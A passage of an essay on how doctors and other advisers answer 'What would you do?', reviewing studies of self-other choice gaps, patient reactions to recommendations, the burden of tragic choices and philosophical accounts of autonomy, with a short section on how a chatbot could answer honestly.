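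The cases were also very brief. *Providing patients with information about treatment choices* (Crawford and Dunlea, 2010), an editorial on the study, points out that the schizophrenia case left out the patient's social support and any risk the illness posed. Psychiatrists may have recommended the injection partly to protect other people. But the editorial notes that protecting others can hardly explain why so many recommended antidepressants for a patient with depression when they themselves would have preferred to wait.

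### Other doctors who choose differently for themselves

*Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* (Ubel and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments in which American primary care doctors either chose a treatment for themselves or recommended one to a patient. The gap between choices and recommendations was smaller among these doctors.

In the first experiment, doctors chose between two operations for colon cancer. One had a higher death rate, while the other could cause complications such as chronic diarrhoea or a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* (Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier version of this scenario, in which 20% of patients died after the simpler operation. The other operation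 killed 16% but carried an extra 1% risk of each of four complications. Four patients in every hundred would therefore survive with a complication instead of dying, so anyone who would rather live with any of those complications than die should choose the second operation. Yet 37.8% of the doctors in the 2011 experiment chose the operation with the higher death rate for themselves, and 24.5% recommended it to a patient.

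Gupta's *What Would You Do, Doc?* describes the second experiment, about a new strain of bird flu. Without treatment, 10% of infected people would die and 30% would need to go to hospital. Treatment would halve both figures, but would itself kill 1% of patients and permanently paralyse 4%, so total deaths would fall from 10% to about 6%. About 63% of doctors choosing for themselves would have refused the treatment, while 48.5% of those advising a patient recommended going without it. In both experiments, fewer than half of the doctors contacted replied, though this matters less for comparing randomly assigned groups than for estimating what American doctors in general would choose.

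A Spanish study, *On defensive decision making* (Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, 2012), also found a large gap. In it, 80 general practitioners and 80 of their patients chose between risky and conservative treatments for themselves. Some of the doctors also decided for their patients, while others predicted what the patients would choose. The doctors picked much more conservative treatments for patients than for themselves, even when they correctly predicted that the patients would prefer the riskier option.

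Their mistake, then, wasn't a failure to understand their patients. They knew what the patients wanted and still chose something else.

### Why the gap exists

Fear of being sued is an obvious explanation, and 93% of the Spanish doctors gave it as a reason for their decisions. *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'* reports that French family doctors were far more willing to take risks with their own health than with their patients', and considers fear of lawsuits as a possible cause. A psychiatrist who recommends waiting might well worry about being blamed for a suicide.

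But people with no patients to sue them also choose differently for others than for themselves. *A matter of perspective* (Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues, 2006) asked survey participants to imagine themselves as a patient, a doctor treating one patient, a medical director writing guidelines, or a parent. According to Scientific American, people in the last three roles were more likely to choose a vaccine than people deciding for themselves, and their choices about chemotherapy followed a similar trend. People imagining themselves as doctors might have considered lawsuits too, but that hardly applies to those imagining themselves as parents. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) found that Chinese medical students also made different choices between surgery and radiotherapy when deciding for themselves and when advising patients.

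Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues were studying omission bias, the tendency to accept a greater risk from doing nothing to avoid a smaller risk from acting. People seem more prone to it when they decide for themselves. This fits the bird flu experiment, in which doctors could refuse treatment, but it can't explain the colon cancer results, because both options were operations.

Another possibility is that advisers concentrate on the main medical outcome, while people choosing for themselves think more about what the treatment would be like. The psychiatrists' ratings give this some support. Those choosing for themselves thought the drugs were as effective as their colleagues did, but expected them to be more unpleasant. They rated the unpleasantness of the injection at 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.4 among those who had heard the patient's question. However, the gap in treatment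 choices remained large after Mendel and colleagues adjusted for such ratings. The psychiatrists may also have given these ratings to justify choices they had already made.

Social expectations may also play a part. In a vaccination experiment, *What Factors Moderate Self-Other Discrepancies in Decision Making?* (2016) found that people deciding for someone else tended to follow social norms about risk. A doctor might also reasonably trust herself to seek help if waiting went badly but be less sure that a patient would, though none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

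Fear of lawsuits probably widens the gap between what practising doctors would choose for themselves and what they recommend to patients, but it can't be the only cause. Doctors also sometimes want more treatment for themselves than they would recommend. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of doctors would have accepted an intensive drug for themselves when it had a 1% chance of helping, but only 3% would have recommended it to a patient. So a patient can't correct for the gap by assuming that doctors always recommend too much.

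*On defensive decision making* suggests that patients could avoid defensive advice by asking what the doctor would do in their situation. The psychiatrists' answers give little reason to expect this to work. The Spanish doctors revealed their own choices on a researcher's questionnaire, but a doctor may be more guarded with a patient who could later complain.

Even a candid answer may not help much. Lind, DelVecchio Good and colleagues (1991), in *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies*, asked 51 oncologists whether they would accept chemotherapy or radiotherapy for various cancers. At least 85% of them agreed in only 37% of the 30 cases involving standard treatments. A patient who asked one of them for a personal choice could easily have heard the opposite from another. A doctor's personal choice may also be worse than what the doctor would recommend, as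 it seems to have been for those who chose the deadlier colon operation. An InSight+ article (2011) suggests that doctors facing their own illness might do better to ask what they would recommend to a patient.

### Should the doctor answer?

In 1999 the paediatrician Robert Truog argued that doctors should be reluctant to answer when parents ask, "If this were your child, what would you do?" Smith (2006), in *The Desperate Parent and the Lure of Experimental Treatment*, quotes his main argument. Truog wrote that a good therapist would rarely tell a client whether to get divorced, and that paediatricians should show similar restraint over questions such as withdrawing life support. In his view, doctors are experts in medical facts, not values, and their job is to guide parents to a choice that is authentically their own.

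There's good reason to worry about a doctor's influence. The InSight+ writer admits giving more weight to advice that begins "If it were me". *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* describes research by Scherr and colleagues on men with prostate cancer, in which the doctor's recommendation influenced the choice of treatment more than the patient's own preference did. The recommendations depended mainly on the man's age and how the cancer looked under the microscope, not on his attitudes. If such a doctor also said what he or she would choose, the patient might give his own wishes even less weight.

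Truog's comparison with a therapist is less convincing. The client knows much more about the marriage than the therapist does, but parents of a very ill child may never have seen how other children lived with the same treatment. Truog also concedes that a doctor can't be completely objective in these conversations, which gives doctors a reason to be open about their values. If a doctor's views affect which facts she mentions and how she describes them, refusing to state those views leaves their influence in place and makes it harder for the parents to notice.

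According to Tucker Edmonds and colleagues, the ethicists Baylis and Downie argue that a doctor who gives a recommendation should disclose the value judgements behind it as well as the facts. They consider "I am not you" an inadequate reply. Several replies to Truog appeared together in 2003. Ross wrote in the title of one that the parents' question "deserves an answer", while another, by Halpern, concerned the need behind the question. Kon returned to the problem in 2006 in *Pediatrics*, which had published Truog's original article.

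Tucker Edmonds and colleagues give an example of how a doctor might disclose the reasons for her own choice. A woman's waters have broken at 23 weeks of pregnancy, and she must decide whether doctors should try to resuscitate the baby. If she asks what the doctor would do, the doctor says that she herself has a demanding job, a four-year-old and little family nearby, that she would worry about the child suffering, and that she might choose comfort care. If the woman asks what she should do, the same doctor might recommend resuscitation, because the woman has said she would always wonder whether her child could have survived. The doctor's reasons help the woman see why the first answer may not apply to her. If the doctor had said only "I'd choose comfort care", the woman might have mistaken a choice based on the doctor's own circumstances for a medical judgement.

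The doctor needs some self-knowledge to do this, and she may not want to discuss her family with a stranger. Baylis and Downie accept that she can decline to share her values if she is open about it. She can also decline to recommend anything if she cannot find out what the patient values.

Other doctors would first ask why the person wants to know, as Mendel and colleagues recommend. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues suggest asking directly, "are you asking me to make a recommendation?" In guidance summarised by the US-based Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), Guttmann and colleagues advise clinicians to learn what matters most to parents before replying.

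Smith's fictional case shows why it can help to ask what someone means by the question. The mother of an eight-year-old with advanced brain cancer has already lost her only other child to the disease. His doctors have suggested stopping treatment, but she has put him in a trial of an experimental drug. She asks a medical student, "Wouldn't you do the same? What's your honest opinion?" She has already decided, so she may want approval or comfort more than advice. If the student said she would have stopped treatment, she would answer the literal question, but perhaps not the one the mother meant. Smith thinks there is no single right reply, and that the student's inexperience and the fact that she doesn't make the decisions both matter.

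Asking first also has risks. If a doctor answers a frightened parent's plain question with another question, the parent may think the doctor is dodging it, and will sometimes be right. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues cite a study in which neonatologists declined to give parents a recommendation even though the doctors were more than 75% certain what should be done. Some of those doctors may have been avoiding their responsibility to advise.

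In most cases the doctor can find out in a sentence or two what the parents are asking, and then answer them. If they can't say what they want, she can describe what different families care about and what she would recommend to each, so that the parents have something to react to. She shouldn't ask what they mean and then use their uncertainty as an excuse to say nothing.

Some parents who ask a doctor "What would you do?" want to share responsibility for the decision. According to Tucker Edmonds and colleagues, some parents with a child in intensive care don't want to be responsible for a life-and-death decision even when they agree with it. The doctor can't remove their grief, but she can tell them that she recommended the decision and will stand by that advice.

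### Putting the question to an AI

The person with the job offer might ask a chatbot, "What would you do?" The chatbot has no career, no ill father and no body to move to the new city. If it replies "I'd take it, I love a fresh start", it is pretending to have a life in which it could accept the job. A doctor who has never had cancer is also guessing when he says he'd have surgery, but his guess is about his own life, and he may one day find out that he was wrong.

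The chatbot can still be honest about how it gives advice. If it tends to favour financial security, for example, it would help the person to know that, for much the same reason that Baylis and Downie want doctors to disclose their values. But the chatbot shouldn't present a tendency to recommend safe jobs as a personal decision to take one.

An AI adviser can truthfully answer the question "What would you choose if you had my values?" by working out which option fits what the person has said. It doesn't need personal experience to see that someone who mentions their father in every message may regret moving away. The information it has limits how good the answer can be, so a chatbot that knows only the salary and the rent should say so and ask for more. It can also give a recommendation as its own judgement, within its developer's rules on stating opinions.

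If the person has already decided to decline a job offer and wants to know whether that's reasonable, the chatbot can check the decision against the facts and the priorities they have described. It can say that the choice makes sense or point out, for example, that they've forgotten the cost of the commute. It can't offer the reassurance of someone who turned down a similar job and was glad they did.

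The chatbot also can't share responsibility the way a doctor can. It has no professional reputation to lose and won't lie awake if the advice turns out badly. It can help the person think through the decision and admit that a recommendation was its own. But saying "we're in this together" would mislead a person who took it to mean that the chatbot would suffer too.

Patients sometimes hope that a personal question will reveal what a doctor privately prefers. A chatbot doesn't choose treatments or jobs for itself, so it has no such preference to reveal. Its advice might still change with the wording of the question, but we can't tell from the German psychiatrists' answers whether it would. Researchers could test this by describing the same job offer to a chatbot many times and varying only whether the person asks "What do you recommend?" or "What would you do if you were me?"

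For the person with the job offer, an honest reply might be: "I can't tell you what I'd do, because I don't have a job or a family. But you've said you'd never forgive yourself for being far away if your father got worse, so I'd recommend declining. Have I understood that correctly?"

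## How do people react when an expert leaves the choice to them?

When a patient asks "What would you do?" and the doctor answers "It's your decision", the patient may conclude that the doctor doesn't know or doesn't want to help, even if the doctor meant to show respect. Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig studied these reactions in six experiments with 3,867 people (*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, 2020).

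In the first study, 196 people in Chicago's parks imagined asking a doctor which of two procedures to have. The doctor reminded them that the procedures had different risks and that either could turn out well. Some then read that the doctor recommended one of them, and others that the doctor told them the choice was theirs. Those who got a recommendation rated the doctor as more helpful and more competent, and said they would be more likely to come back and to recommend the doctor to others.

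The table shows average ratings, from 1 to 7, in this experiment and three later ones.

| Situation | Helpful: left the choice | Helpful: recommended | Would return: left the choice | Would return: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical choice (experiment 1) | 4.04 | 4.58 | 3.76 | 4.33 |
| Medical, financial or workplace choice (2) | 4.25 | 5.26 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| Patient asked what to do (4) | 4.07 | 4.93 | 3.84 | 4.74 |
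| Patient didn't ask (4) | 4.29 | 4.90 | 4.15 | 4.70 |
| Brief advice (5) | 4.31 | 5.07 | 4.04 | 4.75 |
| Advice with extra guidance (5) | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.02 | 5.43 |

Competence ratings differed less, and they didn't differ at all when the adviser was a senior colleague helping with a work presentation. People in the first experiment thought the two doctors were equally ethical. A separate study of visitors to YMCAs, *Experimental evidence showing that physician guidance promotes perceptions of physician empathy*, found that people also rated a doctor who guided the decision as more empathic.

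In the third experiment, participants read about doctors a friend had seen. When they compared two doctors, 67.5% chose the one who gave a recommendation and 32.5% chose the one who left the choice open. When they read about only one doctor, 89% would have accepted a doctor who gave a recommendation, and 78% would have accepted one who left the choice open.

The fifth experiment tested whether people just want more effort from their adviser. In one version, the adviser gave extra guidance by going through similar cases and describing what earlier patients or clients had chosen. People still preferred a recommendation, but the gap in helpfulness ratings was half as large. An adviser who gave this guidance but left the choice open scored slightly higher than one who made a recommendation without it (5.25 against 5.07). Kassirer and colleagues stress that a recommendation helps even when the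 adviser has made an effort, but their results suggest that helping someone think through a choice is worth at least as much.

The first five experiments used imaginary decisions that the researchers had deliberately made difficult. In the sixth, 805 people chose between two raffles in which they could win or lose real money. A fictitious "raffle expert" either told them to pick whichever they were more comfortable with or added a recommendation. Participants then rated the expert and chose how much to pay the expert, up to 10 cents.

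On average, the recommendation made no difference to the ratings or the wage. It helped the expert only with people who found the choice hard. According to the researchers' regression, people who found it as hard as possible would pay an expert who recommended a raffle about one cent more than one who didn't, and people who found it easiest about one cent less. Advisers who leave the choice open earn less only when the choice is difficult, a condition the paper's abstract leaves out.

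### What advisers expected

Kassirer and colleagues also asked 127 physicians how patients would react to each approach. The physicians were divided, with 56% expecting patients to find a doctor who withheld an opinion more competent and 49% expecting them to find that doctor more helpful.

The paper's claim that advisers don't foresee people's reactions didn't hold for the 38 financial advisers in another small survey. Of these, 89% thought clients would find them more helpful if they gave a recommendation, and 97% thought clients would be more likely to return. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that financial advisers thought about how competent and helpful they would seem, while doctors worried more about lawsuits and interfering with patients' preferences.

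### A recommendation under another name

Kassirer and colleagues call an adviser who recommends an option "paternalistic". But in one version of their scenario, the doctor explains both treatments, says that neither is objectively correct, and adds, "if I were you, I would choose Treatment A." The patient can still choose Treatment B. This is an ordinary and quite gentle recommendation. It doesn't meet Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, because the doctor doesn't interfere with the patient's choice, and in most of the experiments the patient has asked for advice.

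The researchers say they don't mean restrictive or coercive paternalism. They use the word because some ethicists worry that patients will give in to any recommendation when there is no right answer. The worry has some basis, since about 92% of the people who received a recommendation in the fifth experiment followed it. But the researchers had deliberately balanced the options, and these people had little else to go on.

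The experiments therefore show that people facing a hard choice tend to prefer an expert who recommends an option to one who doesn't. They don't show that people want an expert to overrule them or book an operation without asking, though someone who read only that people "prefer paternalism to autonomy" could easily think so.

The "autonomy" adviser is also at a disadvantage in most of the experiments because they refuse a direct request, which comes close to abdication. The fourth experiment removed the request from half the scenarios, and people still preferred the adviser who made a recommendation, so irritation at a refusal can't fully explain the preference.

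None of the experiments included a conditional recommendation, such as "if you most want to avoid a second operation, choose A". In the main scenarios, the doctor also didn't ask what the patient cared about and then recommend the option that fitted. Kassirer and colleagues acknowledge that people might like other ways of supporting autonomy at least as much as a recommendation.

### The emotional cost of deciding

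Some choices are painful whichever option a person takes. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents whose newborns had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The researchers contacted the parents two to three months after the death and analysed 19 interviews: nine from the United States, where the parents had made the decision, and ten from France, where the doctors had.

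The American parents often said they felt guilty and couldn't come to terms with what had happened. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most expressed less distress. Nora, a French mother who worked as an intensive care nurse, said she had never blamed herself and didn't regret the decision because she hadn't made it.

American and French parents both wanted to know what was happening to their child, and neither group simply wanted the other's arrangement. One American mother was angry that doctors had operated on her baby without asking her, but she also wondered how they had got her to agree to end treatment. A French mother preferred the doctors to decide, but said they shouldn't be the only ones to decide when to stop treatment.

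Who made the decision may not fully explain the difference in guilt, because the two groups differed in many other ways. American parents were less likely to see the same staff from day to day, and French doctors tended to give less information about alternatives. Attitudes to medical authority may also have differed. Three of the ten French families had a surviving twin, compared with one of the nine American families. American parents also had less control than it might seem, because doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when the baby was already likely to die. The parents may have felt guilty for causing a death they could hardly have prevented.

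To separate the effect of choosing from these differences, Botti and colleagues ran three experiments with students at Cornell University. The students imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator with a brain haemorrhage. In the first experiment, some students chose between withdrawing treatment and continuing it, which carried a 40% risk of death or severe disability. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and decided to withdraw treatment. A third group read only about the decision to withdraw it.

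The main comparison was between students who chose withdrawal themselves and students whose doctors chose it for them. On a scale from 1 to 9, the choosers averaged 7.35 for negative feelings such as guilt and distress, compared with 6.61 for those whose doctors had explained both options before deciding. But students whose doctors decided without mentioning the alternative felt about as bad as the choosers, averaging 7.53. Leaving the decision to doctors seemed to spare people distress only if the doctors explained the options first.

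The choosers felt worse, even though they were more confident that the best decision had been made. They strongly disliked having to choose, rating it 1.6 out of 9, but they didn't want the doctors to choose either, rating that 2.7. Many real parents seemed to feel the same way and wished that nobody had to make the decision.

A second experiment found a similar difference in distress when the doctors decided to continue treatment, whether or not the students agreed with them. The third experiment is more useful to a doctor who has to leave the decision with the parents. For some students, the doctors added that in their opinion withdrawing treatment was the only option, although the parents still had to decide. Students who chose felt worse than students whose doctors decided when the doctors didn't add this opinion (7.42 against 6.40), but about the same when they did (6.81 and 6.89).

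Botti and colleagues think the doctors' statement made the choosers feel less as though they had caused the death. The statement amounted to a very firm recommendation, so a recommendation may ease some of the burden without taking the decision away. But the gap closed partly because the students who weren't choosing felt worse when they heard it. And a doctor who tells parents that nothing else can be done may comfort them, but is misleading them if continuing treatment is a real option.

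### Families who would rather not hear a recommendation

Many families don't want a doctor's recommendation about life support. White, Evans and colleagues (2009), in *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome?*, asked 169 people who were making decisions for critically ill patients to compare two versions of a doctor's discussion with a family. In one, the doctor left the decision to the family. In the other, he said the patient would probably not have wanted to continue aggressive treatment, given the likely outcome.

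The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reports that 56% preferred the version with the doctor's opinion, 42% the version without it, and 2% had no preference. Medical Xpress (2009) quotes J. Randall Curtis, then president of the American Thoracic Society, who had assumed that almost all families would want a recommendation and said the study had changed his practice. Many of the physicians in Kassirer and colleagues' survey made the opposite mistake and underestimated the demand for recommendations.

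The families' reasons included how a recommendation would affect their relationship with the doctor and whether they would regret the decision years later. White and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask families whether they want a recommendation.

The doctor in this study based his opinion on what the patient would have wanted, so the 42% weren't objecting to a doctor who ignored the patient's values. Some may have objected to what he recommended, which was always to limit life support. A wife who still hoped her husband would recover might have welcomed a recommendation to continue.

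### Paying to keep control

Economists and psychologists have tested how much people value control by making them pay for it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method to separate the value of the right to decide from the value of what people gain by using it. Most of their participants valued the right for its own sake.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) describes a task in which skill could not help. In each round, participants saw two shapes, one of which was worth £10, and could pick one themselves or let a computer algorithm pick for them. The winning shape was random, so when they picked for themselves, participants were right half the time and could expect £5 a round. The screen showed each algorithm's success rate and fee. In a second version, a wrong choice lost £10 and a right one lost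 nothing.

Someone who cared only about money would have delegated in half the rounds, but the 50 participants in the analysis delegated in about 29%. They kept the choice nearly half the time when an algorithm would have earned them more, and delegated only about 5% of the time when they would have done better alone.

Using a free algorithm that was right 80% of the time was worth £8 a round, £3 more than choosing alone, but the average participant was about as likely to refuse it as to accept it. The researchers calculated that participants would give up £3.15 a round to keep control over gains and £4.18 to keep control over losses.

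Overconfidence explained only part of this. Participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time, and after the researchers allowed for that belief, the price of control was still £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they had delegated, which suggests they knew control was costing them money. Because every adviser was an algorithm, some may have been avoiding algorithms rather than valuing choice. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people bet on either themselves or a human partner to answer quiz questions correctly. By their own estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time.

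Even when people keep control of a choice, they sometimes value information more than a recommendation. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, compared recommendations for an option, recommendations against one, information about the options, advice on how to decide, and sympathy. As Jarrett (2010) explains in *How to give advice*, hundreds of students imagined hearing these from a friend while making choices such as which job to apply for, and they consistently preferred information. In a second study, students imagined having asked an expert. They again preferred information, but they also particularly welcomed a recommendation, most of all about how to invest an inheritance.

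This fits the experiments by Kassirer and colleagues better than it may seem to, because the advisers in every version gave information, so participants never had to choose between facts and a recommendation.

### Why people might want both advice and control

Getting a recommendation is different from delegating a decision, and this difference explains much of the apparent conflict. The patients in Kassirer and colleagues' scenarios received a recommendation and still made the decision, whereas the participants who chose between shapes could use an algorithm's knowledge only by letting it decide. Someone could easily want a recommendation but refuse to delegate. Some of the Parkinson's patients that Zizzo and colleagues interviewed, for example, wanted their doctor's advice but also wanted to make the final decision.

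This doesn't explain why the French parents seemed to cope better when doctors decided. A gap in expertise may be part of the reason. Two of the French mothers said they lacked the medical knowledge to judge for themselves, whereas picking a shape takes no special knowledge. But knowing that an adviser is better at a task is evidently not enough to make people hand it over. The participants who picked shapes often refused to delegate, even though they could see that many of the algorithms did better than they could.

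How bad the options are probably matters more. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues found, in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, that having a choice made people more satisfied with financial gains but not with losses. Participants in a study by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues paid to keep control over losses too, so a possible bad outcome doesn't by itself make people want to give up a decision. But losing £10 is hardly comparable to losing a child. Choosing may become less pleasant as the options get worse, and become a burden when they are dreadful. No one has tested this by offering the same people choices that range from trivial to tragic.

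The two kinds of decision also differ in how much they give people to regret. Participants in the delegation task never saw whether they had picked the right shape, so they had no particular mistake to blame themselves for, whereas the bereaved parents knew what had followed from their decision. People who fear blaming themselves in that way may want a doctor to recommend an option, or even to decide, so that they don't feel solely responsible. But regret could also make someone want to keep control. A man who lets his surgeon talk him into an operation and is left incontinent may wish he had trusted his own judgement.

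Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value control less when choosing is unpleasant or when they don't want to be responsible for the result. This may be truer of the man with prostate cancer than of the person with the job offer, who can probably look for another job if this one goes badly. But someone who would have to leave a dying father to take the job may find the decision just as hard to bear.

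### Liking the adviser and choosing well

High ratings for an adviser don't show that the advice led to a better choice. In the first and sixth experiments, Kassirer and colleagues picked the recommended option at random, so the recommendation contained no information about which option was better. Participants in the first experiment still thought the doctor who made a recommendation was more competent. In the raffle experiment, people didn't change their relative opinions of the two kinds of expert after seeing what they won or lost.

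People can also turn down help that would benefit them, as when they refused the more accurate algorithms. Ashby, Rakow and Yechiam (2017), in *‘Tis better to choose and lose than to never choose at all*, likewise found that people sometimes entered gambles that lost money on average because they wanted to take an active part.

Outside the laboratory, people often can't check whether an expert's advice was good. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova point out that clients don't see what would have happened otherwise. If the man with prostate cancer has surgery on his doctor's recommendation and recovers well, he may be grateful, but he will never know how he would have fared with monitoring.

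## Does respect for autonomy forbid a recommendation or sometimes require one?

People can like an adviser who has treated them badly. A man may be pleased with a doctor who tells him to have surgery but ignores what he cares about. He may also be annoyed with a doctor who is right not to give her opinion. Whether she is right depends partly on whether respect for his autonomy requires her to keep it to herself.

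### The argument for holding back

Truog thought doctors should be reluctant to tell parents what they would do. His reasons apply to many other advisers, and the general argument goes like this:

1. The best option depends on what the person values.
2. The adviser doesn't know those values as well as the person does.
3. A recommendation will carry undue weight, meaning more influence than it deserves.
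4. The adviser should therefore explain the options and withhold a recommendation.

Quill and Brody (1996), in *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy*, call the resulting practice the "independent choice" model. Doctors who follow it present the options and the odds objectively, but withhold their own experience and recommendations to avoid swaying the patient.

The best option in a preference-sensitive decision does depend on the person's values. But the argument also assumes that an adviser can give the facts without value judgements. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, doubts this, because medical research involves value judgements from the start. For example, anyone deciding whether to offer a screening test has to weigh the harm of missing a disease against the harm of treating healthy people. By the time a doctor describes a test to a patient,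 other people have already made several such judgements for him. Those judgements still affect him if the doctor withholds her own opinion, and he loses the chance to question it.

The claim that people know their own values best goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. Sunstein (2015) explains in *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy* that Mill objected to outsiders overruling people's judgement mainly because outsiders know so much less about their lives. The urologists' poor guesses about what mattered to their patients support his view. But a doctor who doesn't know what a patient values can ask. The man with prostate cancer may know exactly how much he'd hate to leak urine and still need the doctor's knowledge to work out which treatment suits him, given the risk of spread and the years of blood tests. Her ignorance of his values is a good reason to ask about them before recommending anything,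 but it doesn't justify withholding a recommendation once he has answered.

The worry about undue weight has better support. In one of Kassirer and colleagues' experiments, nearly everyone who received a recommendation followed it. Sunstein describes a study of advance directives, forms on which people say what care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. On some forms the researchers had already ticked answers that favoured relieving pain even if it shortened life, and on others they had ticked answers that favoured living as long as possible. People could change an answer by ticking a different one and initialling it. They were no less likely to keep the ticked answers when the researchers told them about the ticks and explained that another group had the opposite ones.

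Sunstein takes this as evidence that people don't mind such defaults. It could also mean that warning people about an influence does little to weaken it. That should worry any doctor who hopes that disclosing her values will make her recommendation harmless. However, a pre-ticked box comes with no reasons and nobody to argue with, so a recommendation made in conversation may be easier to resist.

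A recommendation can also have a lot of influence without having too much. Brown draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who treats what other people tell us as a kind of evidence, to be trusted as far as we have reason to think them knowledgeable, careful and well-meaning. A patient can reasonably give heavy weight to a good surgeon's estimate of the risk of leakage, but he would be wrong to give the same weight to her view of how much leakage matters. If she gives her reasons, he can distinguish the estimate from the value judgment.

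Even if a recommendation would carry too much weight, that justifies withholding it only if the person would choose better, or more freely, without it. Quill and Brody say the independent choice model confuses autonomy with independence and wrongly assumes that a doctor's influence inevitably makes a patient less free. They propose "enhanced autonomy" instead, in which doctor and patient exchange views, the doctor makes recommendations and argues for them where the two disagree, and the patient makes the final choice.

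Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy supports them. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he argues that people are autonomous when they reflect on the influences that move them and identify with those influences, provided they do so in the right way. By that standard, a man who has thought about why he trusts his surgeon can follow her advice and remain autonomous, as long as she hasn't deceived or manipulated him. Brown quotes Dworkin's later warning that if autonomy required real independence from others, it would be inconsistent with loyalty, commitment and love.

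The argument for restraint therefore supports requiring an adviser to learn what the person cares about before recommending anything, and to give reasons the person can reject. It doesn't show that the adviser should refuse to recommend.

### Choosing not to choose

Respect for autonomy can also support giving a recommendation, because people choose which decisions to make themselves. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) use the title phrase for choosing a strategy that makes ordinary decisions easier or less prone to error, such as adopting a rule, taking a small, easily reversed step, tossing a coin or asking someone else to decide. In a later chapter with the same title, Sunstein (2023) writes that delegation makes sense when people know a trustworthy person who would decide well, and they dislike making the decision, don't trust their own judgement or want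 to avoid responsibility.

If delegating is one way of running one's own life, an adviser who insists that people choose for themselves may be overriding a choice they have already made. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), and argues against it using Mill's claim that people are the best judges of their own interests. If Jones judges that a specialist would pick a better health plan for him than he would, anyone who trusts Jones to know what is good for him should accept that judgement too.

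The American legal scholar Carl Schneider had made a similar complaint about medical ethics in *The Practice of Autonomy* (1998). He criticised "mandatory autonomy", the idea that patients ought to make their own medical decisions whether they want to or not, and argued from surveys and patients' memoirs that many don't want to. The surveys of control preferences only partly support him. Few patients wanted to leave everything to the doctor, so most would lose something if doctors stopped consulting them.

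On both Sunstein's and Dworkin's definitions, refusing to decide for someone is paternalistic only if it is done for that person's own good. A hospital that makes patients choose because it fears lawsuits is protecting itself, so it is not being paternalistic. Its patients may be just as badly off, but the objection is that the hospital has let them down, not that it thinks it knows best.

A right to delegate a decision also doesn't oblige anyone in particular to accept it. A friend who won't decide about the job offer hasn't overridden the person's wishes, and the person can ask someone else. But a patient in hospital may have nobody else to ask, and not choosing will have consequences for him too. If the man with prostate cancer can't pick a treatment and no one will help him, he'll go without one, possibly without even the regular tests that make monitoring reasonably safe.

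Sunstein suggests asking people whether they want to choose. A doctor might offer to go through the treatments in detail or to start with the one she thinks fits best. This respects both people who want to decide and people who don't, though Sunstein admits that some would rather not face even that question.

So far the argument shows that an adviser may recommend, or sometimes decide, without disrespecting anyone. We need a further step to show that autonomy can require a recommendation, and Brown provides most of it. She argues that people can't act on their values if they are badly mistaken about what their options involve. A man who doesn't know that a vasectomy will make him infertile can't autonomously choose to have one, even if nobody has pressured him.

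The same reasoning applies to the doctor's overall judgement. The man with prostate cancer may know every figure from the trial and still be unable to tell which treatment fits his priorities. If his doctor can tell, he needs her opinion to act on his own values, just as he needed the figures. When he asks for it and she could responsibly give it, withholding it leaves him less able to direct his own life. Respect for his autonomy, and not just kindness, therefore gives her a reason to speak.

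### Raz's test for following someone else's judgement

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can submit to another person's judgement and remain autonomous. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets out two opposed answers. Robert Paul Wolff thought authority was incompatible with moral autonomy, while Joseph Raz thought it could be legitimate if it served the people subject to it.

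Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions in Raz's account:

- **Normal justification.** People will do better at what they already have reason to do if they try to follow the authority than if they don't.
- **Independence.** On this matter, it is more important to act on those reasons well than to decide for oneself.
- **Dependence.** The authority bases its instructions on the reasons that already apply to the people who receive them.

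Suppose the man with prostate cancer has chosen surgery, and an anaesthetist decides which drugs will keep him unconscious. Her authority over the drugs meets all three conditions. He will do far better with her choice than with his own. Hardly anyone would care more about choosing these drugs personally than about waking up safely. And she chooses them to keep him safe and free of pain, which is what he wants too.

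A surgeon who chose between surgery and monitoring for him would have more trouble. Whether he'd do better by obeying her depends on how he ranks a longer life, continence and sex, which she may not know. She might also fail the dependence condition, as the Spanish doctors did when they knowingly chose against their patients' preferences.

The independence condition matters most for choices about how to live. Raz thinks people partly create their own moral world, because committing to projects and relationships makes those things valuable to them. When the person with the job offer decides whether to go or stay, they are partly settling how much their career and their father will matter in their life, as well as trying to discover which they care about more. A wise friend might predict which choice would make them happier, but if the right choice depends on a commitment they haven't made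 yet, there may be no correct answer for the friend to find.

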